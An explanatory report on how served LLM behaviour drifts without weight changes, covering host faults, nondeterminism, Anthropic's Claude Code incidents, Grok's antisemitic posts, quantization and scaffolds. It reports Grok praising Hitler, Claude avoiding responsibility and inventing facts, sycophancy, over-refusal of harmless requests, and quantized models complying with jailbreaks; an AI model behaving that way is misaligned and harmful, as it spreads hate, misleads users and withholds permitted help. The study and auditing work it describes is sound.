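However, the share of attempted calls that were valid fell from 88% to 76%. With the template working, the model attempted five times as many calls, and some were for tools that were not in the request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with its "Enforcer", which restricts the model to tokens that fit the tools in the request. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. Moonshot's perfect score is therefore partly due to the Enforcer, and a developer who tested Kimi K2 on Moonshot's service and then ran the weights elsewhere would lose that safeguard.

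An operator who tracked only completed requests would have missed both the fault and its repair, because the software completed 3,997 of the 4,000 requests (99.9%) before the repair and the same number after it.

### Differences between hosts

Moonshot ran the same test on companies that host Kimi K2. These are some of the November 2025 results:

| Service or software | F1 score against Moonshot's service | Calls attempted | Share valid |
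|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| vLLM, after repair | 83.6% | 1,325 | 76% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84% |

Together called tools in about the same cases as Moonshot's own service, but more than a quarter of its calls were invalid. Groq's calls were valid more often, but it matched Moonshot's service less closely on when to call tools. Nebius had both problems. Moonshot competes with these hosts, and its F1 score measures agreement with its own service rather than whether a tool call was a good idea. Validity is less open to dispute, because a program checks each call against a fixed format. Moonshot has also published its code and half of the test requests.

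The same problem occurred with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested the model on a mathematics competition. The median score was 93.3% at six hosts but 80.0% on Microsoft's Azure. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning effort, so every request got medium effort instead of high. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure also scored 93.3%. The lowest score, 36.7%, came from CompactifAI, which compresses models and so was not running the original weights.

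### What the Kimi Vendor Verifier tests

In 2026, Moonshot released a broader set of tests, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside its K2.6 model.

| Test | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Parameter check | Hosts that accept the wrong sampling settings |
| OCRBench | Basic failures in handling images, within five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing varied images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Memory faults and losses from compression that show up only in long answers |
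| K2VV ToolCall | Tool calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format |
| SWE-Bench | Failures in complete programming tasks |

The parameter check is the cheapest to run. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, the check sends short dummy requests, some with forbidden settings, and a host passes only if it rejects the forbidden settings and accepts the defaults. Moonshot has not released its version of the SWE-Bench test, which depends on a separate secure environment for running code.

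Running the tests one after another takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. A host can do that before launching a model, but few customers could repeat it every week. Repeat tests matter because a pass covers only the host's setup on the day of the test. The host can later update its software, compress the weights to save money or change a default setting. Moonshot promises a public leaderboard with continuing tests, which should catch accidental changes. Customers could also run the parameter and tool-call tests at intervals, since these need less computing than the full set.

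Deliberate cheating is harder to catch. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest host could recognise unusual test requests and send only those to the genuine model.

### Checking whether a service runs the stated model

Customers who suspect a substitution can test for it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines the task as deciding whether a service's answers come from the advertised model's probability distribution. The alternatives include a smaller model from the same family and a further-trained version of the advertised model. The auditor collects many answers from the service and many from a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two sets with a statistical test. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference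 weights.

*One Token Is Enough* also proposes a cheaper method. When asked for a random choice, such as a random number, language models give some answers more often than others, and these answers differ from model to model. An auditor can therefore identify a model from many one-token answers.

A failed test doesn't prove that the host swapped the model. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that existing tests compare a service with a single reference setup, so an honest host that changes its sampling settings or system prompt can appear dishonest. Kimi K2 on vLLM would probably have failed a comparison with Moonshot's service, although the weights were genuine. A service could also pass a test despite a faulty tool-call parser. One method compares how models continue passages from Wikipedia, which would not exercise the parser.

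### Different answers at temperature zero

Identical requests to a single service can get different answers even at temperature zero, when chance should play no part. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were always the same, according to Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels*. The next token was the same in 992 answers, and the other eight shared a different one.

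Rounding is part of the cause. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. Serving software batches several customers' requests together, and the batch size depends on how busy the service is. The software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, which slightly changes the probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but customers can't control which batch their request joins.

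Tiny numerical changes can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there.

He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them. All 1,000 answers then came out identical, but the new calculations were slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, another open-source serving program. In one test, 50 trials that had produced up to 18 different answers now produced one, but processing took 34% longer on average. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents a similar option. Repeatable answers can still be wrong, and with the template fault,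 Kimi K2 would have failed in the same way every time.

This kind of variation can also distort test scores. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, in bf16, a common 16-bit number format. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups was 9 percentage points, or about three problems, on a 30-problem mathematics test, and 1 point on a 500-problem test. With 32-bit numbers, it fell to zero on the short test and 0.1 points on the long one. An operator who sees a score drop by a few points on a short test therefore can't conclude that anything important has changed.

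### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

When Jason Clinton defended Claude in April 2024, he also said that Anthropic didn't "see anywhere where drift could happen", as Willison recorded. Users had good reason to complain in August and September 2025, although the weights were again not the cause. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that served the models. By then Anthropic was running Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each kind needed its own software adjustments.

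The first fault began on August 5, initially sending 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made these errors far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, they affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages usually went to the same servers, so the problem was concentrated among some users.

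The second fault began on August 25 with a wrong setting on Google's chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, and some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.

The third was a flaw in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which a workaround for another bug had hidden since December 2024. Anthropic removed the workaround in late August, believing it had fixed the underlying cause, and the shortcut then sometimes dropped the most likely token. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact method and used 32-bit numbers for more of the calculation, which was slightly less efficient.

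Anthropic corrected the first fault on September 4, 30 days after it began. Its benchmarks and safety evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and three faults with different symptoms produced contradictory complaints. On September 9, Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) listed only two faults. Three days later the company added that the second had also affected another model, Opus 3.

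Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Tests on a separate copy of the model could not have found the routing fault, because they would have bypassed the router. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that Anthropic must check every infrastructure change on all three kinds of chips it uses.

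### Lower precision and refusals

Hosts can save memory and money by storing weights with fewer bits, which is called quantization. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of 16 values and takes about a quarter of the space. Such a copy technically has different weights, although nobody has retrained the model. Hosts and hobbyists usually offer these copies under the original model's name. Two 2026 studies found that the copies can differ in which harmful requests they refuse.

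Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and precision across six small models. In nine of them, the quality of ordinary answers improved or fell by less than 2 percentage points, while the refusal rate for harmful requests dropped by 12 to 68 points. A host that checked only quality would probably have approved all nine. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods of making 4-bit copies. In the worst case, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the quality score rose by 8 points while the refusal rate fell by 68. Formats with five or more bits per weight produced no such cases.

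Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that refusals can also increase. A 4-bit copy of a slightly larger Llama 3.2 complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's refusals, compared with 45.0% for the original. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so its judgement had not improved. However, when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original, according to an AI judge. Human labels suggested a larger increase. A third model showed no clear change.

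Kaya tested whether any errors of that size would have the same effect by adding random errors as large as the rounding errors to the weights. Averaged over several attempts, these had almost no effect on refusals. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the direction of the change. The effect therefore depends on how a particular copy rounds the weights. The number of bits doesn't predict it, since another 4-bit format changed neither Llama nor Qwen.

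This helps explain why the two studies disagree about the same Llama model, which refused less often in Kadadekar's 4-bit copies and more often in Kaya's. The studies used different rounding methods and prompts. Both covered only small models, so the size of the effect in a model like Kimi K2 is unknown. Kaya concludes that developers need to compare each copy with its original. They should look at overall refusal rates rather than single answers, because even for 8-bit copies, whose refusal rates did not clearly change, the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. The Kimi Vendor Verifier would not show whether refusal rates had changed, since none of its six tests measures refusals.

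## Claude Code and Grok: changed instructions around a language model

Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 were in the software that ran Claude. When users of Claude Code complained again in spring 2026, the causes were in the scaffold around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, describes three changes, none of them to the weights. The changes did not affect developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface. Nine months earlier, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had begun praising Hitler in posts, which xAI also blamed on a change in instructions.

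### Three changes in seven weeks

Claude Code is an agent that reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished a programming task. The models behind it reason in writing before they act, and a setting called effort controls how much they reason. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Code used high effort by default. Some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen, so on March 4 Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, so on April 7 Anthropic raised it again.

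The second problem was a bug. At each step, Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation so far, normally including the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy, called a cache, to avoid processing the same text every time. If a user leaves a session idle for more than an hour, the cache is gone and the servers must process the whole conversation again. On March 26, Anthropic tried to reduce this work by deleting old reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead, the program deleted old reasoning at every later turn and kept only the latest block.

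If Claude had rewritten a function because a test failed, the conversation would still contain the new function after the deletion but not the reason for it, so Claude might undo the work or repeat the test. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The shortened conversations also no longer matched the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some people used up their allowance sooner than expected. The company fixed the bug on April 10.

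On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. The same day, the company added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited Opus 4.7 and older models to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more. The quality of the code fell, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. Anthropic had already observed that writing at length makes Opus 4.7 better at hard problems, which may explain the drop in quality.

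### Why the decline looked random

| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Deleted reasoning | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | yes | no | no |
| March 26–April 6 | yes | yes | no |
| April 7–9 | no | yes | no |
| April 10–15 | no | no | no |
| April 16–20 | no | no | yes |

The changes affected users differently. Those who had chosen high effort by hand were not affected by the lower default, and those who never returned to an old session were not affected by the bug. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained of two weeks of sloppy work with effort set to the maximum. The lower default can't have caused this, but the deleted reasoning could have. The article appeared on April 14, when by Anthropic's account none of the three changes was in force, though people who had not yet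 installed the repaired version may still have had the bug.

Together, such reports looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its own tests did not reproduce the problems either.

### What the checks missed

Anthropic had found in its tests that lower effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and it accepted that tradeoff. The loss could still have been large on the hardest tasks, which many of the complaints were about.

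The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so tests that always started a new session could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that staff were using different builds from customers. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

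Some people work mostly in idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a "corner case". Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open on one computer and estimated spending more time in them than in new sessions. A test plan based on how customers use the product would have given idle sessions more weight.

The length limit passed several weeks of internal testing because the tests were too narrow. Anthropic found the harm only when it ran a broader set of tests during ablation, a method that compares scores for the full system prompt with scores for a version missing one line to measure that line's effect. One of the broader tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Users could not have separated the effect of the new line from that of the new model, since both arrived on the same day. The drop on Opus 4.6, which was then two months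 old, shows that the new weights were not the cause.

A drop of 3% is hard to distinguish from random variation. Suppose a model completes 70% of tasks with one prompt and 67% with another. Testers would need roughly 3,750 independent attempts with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both prompts the same tasks usually reduces that number. Anthropic does not report the size of its test or whether the 3% is in percentage points.

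Removing one line at a time can also miss the effect of lines that overlap. If two lines both ask for short answers, removing either one leaves the other, and the score may not change. This is a practical concern, because Anthropic writes that the length limit caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes". InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who reported that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after the repair.

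### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic said it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and continue the ablations. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and said it would send instructions meant for one model only to that model. It would also put any change that might make Claude less capable through a trial period and a gradual release, and have more staff use exactly the same build as the public.

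These controls address the length limit better than the caching bug, because Anthropic regarded the caching change as an efficiency improvement and might not have put it through the trial period. To catch bugs, the company is improving its automated code reviewer. In a retrospective test, Opus 4.7 found the faulty code when it had access to the related repositories, while Opus 4.6 missed it.

Anthropic also promised to use X and GitHub to explain its product decisions. A commenter quoted by InfoQ wanted it to also notify users whenever the system prompt changes. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a signal during an incident and an explanation several weeks later is not enough.

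Anthropic had announced the lower default. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the company, when asked about the complaints, pointed to a March 6 post in which Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told users how to change the setting. But nobody could have announced the bug before finding it, so a customer who read every notice would have known about only part of the problem.

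### Evidence from one team's session logs

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, who filed a complaint on GitHub in early April. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post about the dispute, credits Ben Vanik with the data analysis. The full text, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), draws on 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. It reports that Claude had stopped studying code before changing it.

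| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files Claude had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| January 30–February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| February 13–March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| March 8–23 | 2.0 | 33.7% |

Most of this decline came before the change in default that Anthropic gave as its explanation. Claude was already reading only 2.8 files per edit in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before that change. One possible cause is Opus 4.6, which was released in February with "adaptive thinking", a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason about each task. If so, part of the decline came from a change of model and isn't an example of behaviour changing while the weights stayed the same.

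The user's workload also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more, across ten projects, in March. The percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the earliest period and about 14,900 in the last, so the baseline is small and may reflect easier or different tasks. The report also counts 173 times after March 8 that a script caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility, compared with none before. But the user wrote the script in response to such incidents, so the zero is weak evidence of how often they had happened earlier.

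Cherny objected that the analysis probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had begun to hide the model's reasoning from users without reducing it. This is a fair objection to the estimates of reasoning length from March onwards. It doesn't apply to the counts of files read, or to late February, when the logs still contained the full reasoning and its estimated median length had already fallen by 67%. However, Claude wrote the report from the user's logs, and its explanation that too little reasoning caused the decline is a hypothesis.

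Anthropic later confirmed that it had lowered the default effort and that a bug had deleted reasoning, both of which fit the symptoms in March. It did not confirm the decline in February or the report's suggestion that the amount of reasoning depended on server load. It denied to Axios that a shortage of computing power was the reason for the changes.

Cherny acknowledged another possible cause that is missing from the April 23 account. Writing on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, he described five transcripts from a user who had requested high effort every time. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version number. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was the cause and suggested switching it off. One user replied that this helped enormously, while another still got poor results.

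*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports two other outside figures. The security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in code quality, but the article gives few details of the method. Veracode, another security company, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. This comparison is between different models and shows almost no decline.

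### Grok's 16 hours

Grok replies publicly on the social network X when someone tags it in a post. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated antisemitic claims about people with Jewish surnames. The site *groks instructies* reproduces xAI's July 12 explanation. The table combines that explanation with press reports and lists times in US Pacific time.

| July 2025 | Event |
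|---|---|
| 4 | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| 6–8 | xAI edits Grok's public system prompt several times |
| 7, about 11 pm | A code update starts adding old instructions to Grok's input |
| 8, morning | xAI notices bad replies and begins to investigate |
| 8, about 3:13 pm | xAI disables Grok's replies on X |
| 9 | xAI launches a new model, Grok 4 |
| 12 | xAI publishes its explanation and turns the replies back on |

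According to xAI, the update was in code that ran before the request reached the model. It restored 11 instructions that the company had retired. Some were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. xAI removed lines and repeated the experiment, as Anthropic later did with Claude Code, and singled out three instructions: not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep it engaging.

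The instruction about tone made Grok's behaviour depend on what other users had written in the thread. It might have produced only a cheerful reply to a post about football, but xAI found that when a post was hateful, Grok prioritised matching its style over refusing. Threads on X change constantly, so the instruction could have passed a test on ordinary posts.

xAI says it normally tests Grok's system prompt and tools against simulated X users before a release. It does not say whether this update went through those tests. A test of the prompt as written would have missed lines that other code added afterwards, just as anyone who checked only Kimi K2's weights would have missed its template fault.

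### xAI's claim that the model was not the cause

xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". Some evidence supports this. The company says that no other service using its models had the problem, and Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reports that people could still talk to Grok in a private tab after xAI had frozen its account. xAI also says that it replayed the threads that had triggered the bad replies and confirmed the repair, but it published no results.

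Even if the claim is right in every detail, it covers only what changed. A model's response to an instruction depends on its training, and another model might have refused to praise Hitler when given the same 11 lines. Musk said on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which describes a tendency of the model as much as a fault in the code.

The timing is also in doubt. On July 8, Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* described a turn towards antisemitism "over the last couple days", but the fault xAI described began late on July 7. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council pointed out that Grok had already used one antisemitic catchphrase hundreds of times. He blamed prompts from a few days earlier. A Grok reply quoted by The Independent dated its new manner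 to a "July 5 update", but a chatbot's statements about its own updates are unreliable.

If some of the posts came before 11 pm on July 7, the added instructions can't have caused them, but the public prompt might have. Over the holiday weekend, xAI had told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025). eWeek reports that the offensive posts seemed to start only after these edits, and that xAI then deleted the line about politically incorrect claims. But The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that the repaired prompt again included a version of that line. This suggests that the line alone was not enough to cause the posts, though xAI had changed other parts of the prompt too.

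The weights may also have changed. Musk did not make clear on July 4 whether the improvement he announced was a new prompt, further training or both. In its first public response on July 8, xAI mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved", and the launch of Grok 4 the next day made a later comparison harder. Outsiders could see the posts and the published prompt, but not the added instructions, the model version or its training data. After July 12 they could have tried the 11 lines on any Grok model available to developers, but they would not have known whether that model had written the posts.

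xAI had published the prompt in response to an earlier incident. In May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and pets. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt and promised stricter review, a round-the-clock monitoring team and public prompts, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Two months later, the public file did not show all of Grok's instructions, because the old ones entered by another route. The same article describes tests from April in which Grok's answers about Musk had changed although, by xAI's account, the prompt had not.

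### Search results as a changing input

Grok 4 then had a separate problem that began with its search tool. When asked for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme about the events of July 8, and based its answer on that. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's July 15 description of the fault.

In a feedback loop, Grok's replies became news and jokes, search engines indexed them, and a newer model read them as information about itself. This required no edit to the weights or the system prompt. Even a thorough test of the surname question in June would have missed the problem, because the meme did not exist yet. Any model that can search the web takes input that strangers change every day, including some text about the model itself.

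Grok 4 had a related habit that shows how search can interact with training. When users asked for its opinion on a contested subject, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what Musk or xAI had said. The published instructions did not tell it to do this.

xAI responded to both problems with more instructions. One required answers to come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and to avoid searching for them. These lines reduce the risk from the meme, but they also stop Grok from looking up accurate reports about itself. For the habit of consulting Musk's views, xAI promised a change to the model as well, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The company evidently did not expect the prompt alone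 to be enough.

### Who noticed first, and how soon

xAI disabled Grok's replies about 16 hours after the update. Anthropic took 34 days to reverse the lower default, 15 to fix the bug and four to remove the length limit. The lower default is a special case, because Anthropic knew about the change from the start and needed the time to accept that it was a mistake.

Much of the difference comes from how visible the failures were. Anyone on X could see Grok's posts praising Hitler, and one such post was enough to show that something was wrong. A programmer who gets a poor answer from Claude Code can't tell whether the product has got worse or the task was hard, and other customers never see the answer. Automated use makes a decline even harder to notice. A commenter quoted by InfoQ warned that when no person is watching, a drop in quality may become apparent only several tasks later.

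Customers noticed the problems with Claude Code before Anthropic understood them, and the company credits people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. It is less clear whether users noticed Grok's problems before xAI did. xAI says it "observed undesired responses" on the morning of July 8, without saying how. *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025) reports that the company removed posts after users complained, and xAI's first statement thanked X's users for helping it find problems quickly. If the behaviour began during the weekend, detection took days.

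Grok's failure produced worse content, spreading hatred to a large public audience. Claude Code's failure was milder in each instance, but it lasted for weeks and affected people's work. Anthropic can't recall code that customers have already put into their own software, whereas xAI could delete Grok's posts. According to Nolan, Dave Kennedy, the head of TrustedSec, warned that inexperienced developers might not catch the defects.

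## The same language models tested with different scaffolds and users

Anthropic learned from customers' complaints that changes around its model had made Claude Code worse. Researchers can test for such effects by asking a model the same questions directly and through several scaffolds. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) did this with six models as they stood in February 2026 and scored 60,112 answers. Gringras pre-registered the study by filing the hypotheses and planned analysis with a registry before collecting the data.

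### Three scaffolds and four safety tests

Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, here a calculator, a notepad and a text search of the question itself. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model checks the first copy's answer for bias, flattery and errors, and the first copy may revise it once. In map-reduce, one call to the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer each part, and a final call combines the answers.

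| Test | What a safe answer does | Safe answers in direct use | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoids a common misconception | 83.5% | −19.3 points |
| BBQ | Avoids relying on a social stereotype | 90.8% | about −8 points |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Refuses harmful requests and helps with harmless ones | 74.5% | +8.4 points |
| Sycophancy | Resists siding with the user's stated views | 33.8% | +0.4 points |

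Across all four tests, 75.9% of answers were safe in direct use and 68.6% with map-reduce. The drop of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1) means one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. ReAct and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter.

The critic scaffold had a small effect on average, but some of its effects on particular types of question were larger. On BBQ questions whose text contains the answer, it cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. On ambiguous questions, where the correct response is that the text doesn't say, accuracy rose slightly, from 96.8% to 98.6%. TruthfulQA scores also rose, by 4.1 points.

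### Opposite effects on the same questions

The sycophancy average barely moved with map-reduce because large changes in individual models cancelled out.

| Model | Resisted the user's view, direct | Resisted the user's view, map-reduce | Change in safe answers over all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −15.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | −6.9 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −15.1 points |
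| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | −6.1 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +0.9 points |

Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same 500 questions. The sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, has no sycophancy results because Gringras discarded 2,000 answers that had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead.

Each sycophancy question describes a user and the user's opinions, but a model that splits up the question may not pass this description on to the workers. Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions half the time. When they did, Opus resisted the user's view in 18.7% of cases, compared with 46.0% when they didn't. Llama 4 passed on such details only a quarter of the time, so its workers usually answered without knowing what the user wanted to hear. This could explain the opposite results, but Gringras looked for the pattern only after seeing the data,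 and the questions in the two groups may differ in other ways.

### The missing answer options

The losses on TruthfulQA and BBQ have a better-tested explanation. Both are multiple-choice tests, and splitting the question usually removed the choices. Gringras recorded the text sent to the model in 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options appeared in 75 of the original questions but in only 8 of the 423 worker inputs. The final call included the full question again, but it built on answers that workers had produced without the choices.

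Gringras then reran 200 of the questions with the options added to every worker's input. Opus had given 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 with map-reduce. With the options added, it gave 186, recovering 91% of the loss. DeepSeek recovered 66%, Mistral 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama 4 none. The added text also told workers to consider the options, so the options alone may not explain the recovery.

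When Gringras had five models reason at length without splitting the question, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, so longer reasoning was not the problem. The number of calls didn't matter much either. A chain of four calls with mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model, while the same chain with strongly worded instructions to check for bias cut it by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral.

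Scaffolds with the same name can have different effects. In the software library LangChain's version of map-reduce, workers also see the original question. In a small test of 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, this version lowered accuracy by 4 points, while Gringras's version lowered it by 28.

### Changed behaviour or changed measurement

Scaffold type explained only 0.5% of the variance in the results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Scaffolds can matter more than this suggests, because such shares are usually small for yes-or-no results. Based on the published averages, a drop of 7 points in one of four setups accounts for only about 0.4% of the variance, because most of the variation is between individual answers. Opposite effects in different models also cancel out in the 0.5% figure. The figure does show that a regulator learns little from knowing only a product's scaffold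 type.

Question format had a larger effect than most scaffolds. Gringras asked five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended answers scored 4.8 points higher on bias, 5.7 higher on truthfulness and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 did better than Opus in multiple-choice form (57.1% against 42.1%) but worse in open-ended form (60.0% against 75.0%). A program scored the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the open-ended ones, so the difference in scoring may explain part of these gaps.

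Map-reduce made the models' final answers to multiple-choice questions worse, which matters to a company whose software has a model choose from fixed options. But people seldom type lettered options into a chatbot, so the drop may not mean that the models are less safe in ordinary use. In the format experiment, Gringras used a version of map-reduce that gave every worker the whole question, and the number of safe or correct open-ended answers hardly changed, from 843 to 837 out of 1,100.

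The refusal test is better evidence of a change in behaviour, because it uses ordinary requests with no answer options for a scaffold to drop, and the same model judged the answers in every setup. With map-reduce, Llama 4's refusal rate for unsafe requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. Yet the combined score on this test rose, so a regulator who saw only that score would think map-reduce had made the models safer. The score rose because three quarters of the requests are harmless and some models refused fewer of those. GPT-5.2's refusal rate for harmless requests, for example, fell from 57.1% to 37.1%.

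What a regulator should do depends on which of these has happened. If a scaffold makes a model comply with more harmful requests, the company needs to change the product, and an approval based on direct use no longer covers it. Restricting the product would not protect anyone if the scaffold only removes text that the test depends on. In that case, the test needs to change. Gringras recommends testing in both question formats and checking which information reaches each call. Checking the calls would have revealed the missing options without any scoring.

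The study's ReAct agent could not search the internet and used a tool in only about a quarter of its answers, so its small effect is weak evidence about agents with powerful tools. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, though the drop with map-reduce is still 5.6 points when Opus is excluded. The benchmarks don't cover the most dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons.

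### How much a scaffold changes what a model can do

Scaffolds can have much larger effects on a model's success at long tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 tasks from CORE-Bench v1.1, in which an agent must rerun the code behind a published paper and report a result. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
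|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.3% (36.2–66.1) | 100% (91.0–100) |
| OpenCode | 84.6% (70.3–92.8) | 82.1% (67.3–91.0) |
| The developer's own (Codex CLI or Claude Code) | 94.9% (83.1–98.6) | 92.3% (79.7–97.3) |

GPT-5.4 solved 20 tasks with CORE-Agent and 37 with Codex CLI at the same reasoning effort. CORE-Agent was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 and the best for Opus 4.6, so a tester who used only CORE-Agent would have seen a 49-point gap between two models that did about equally well with other scaffolds.

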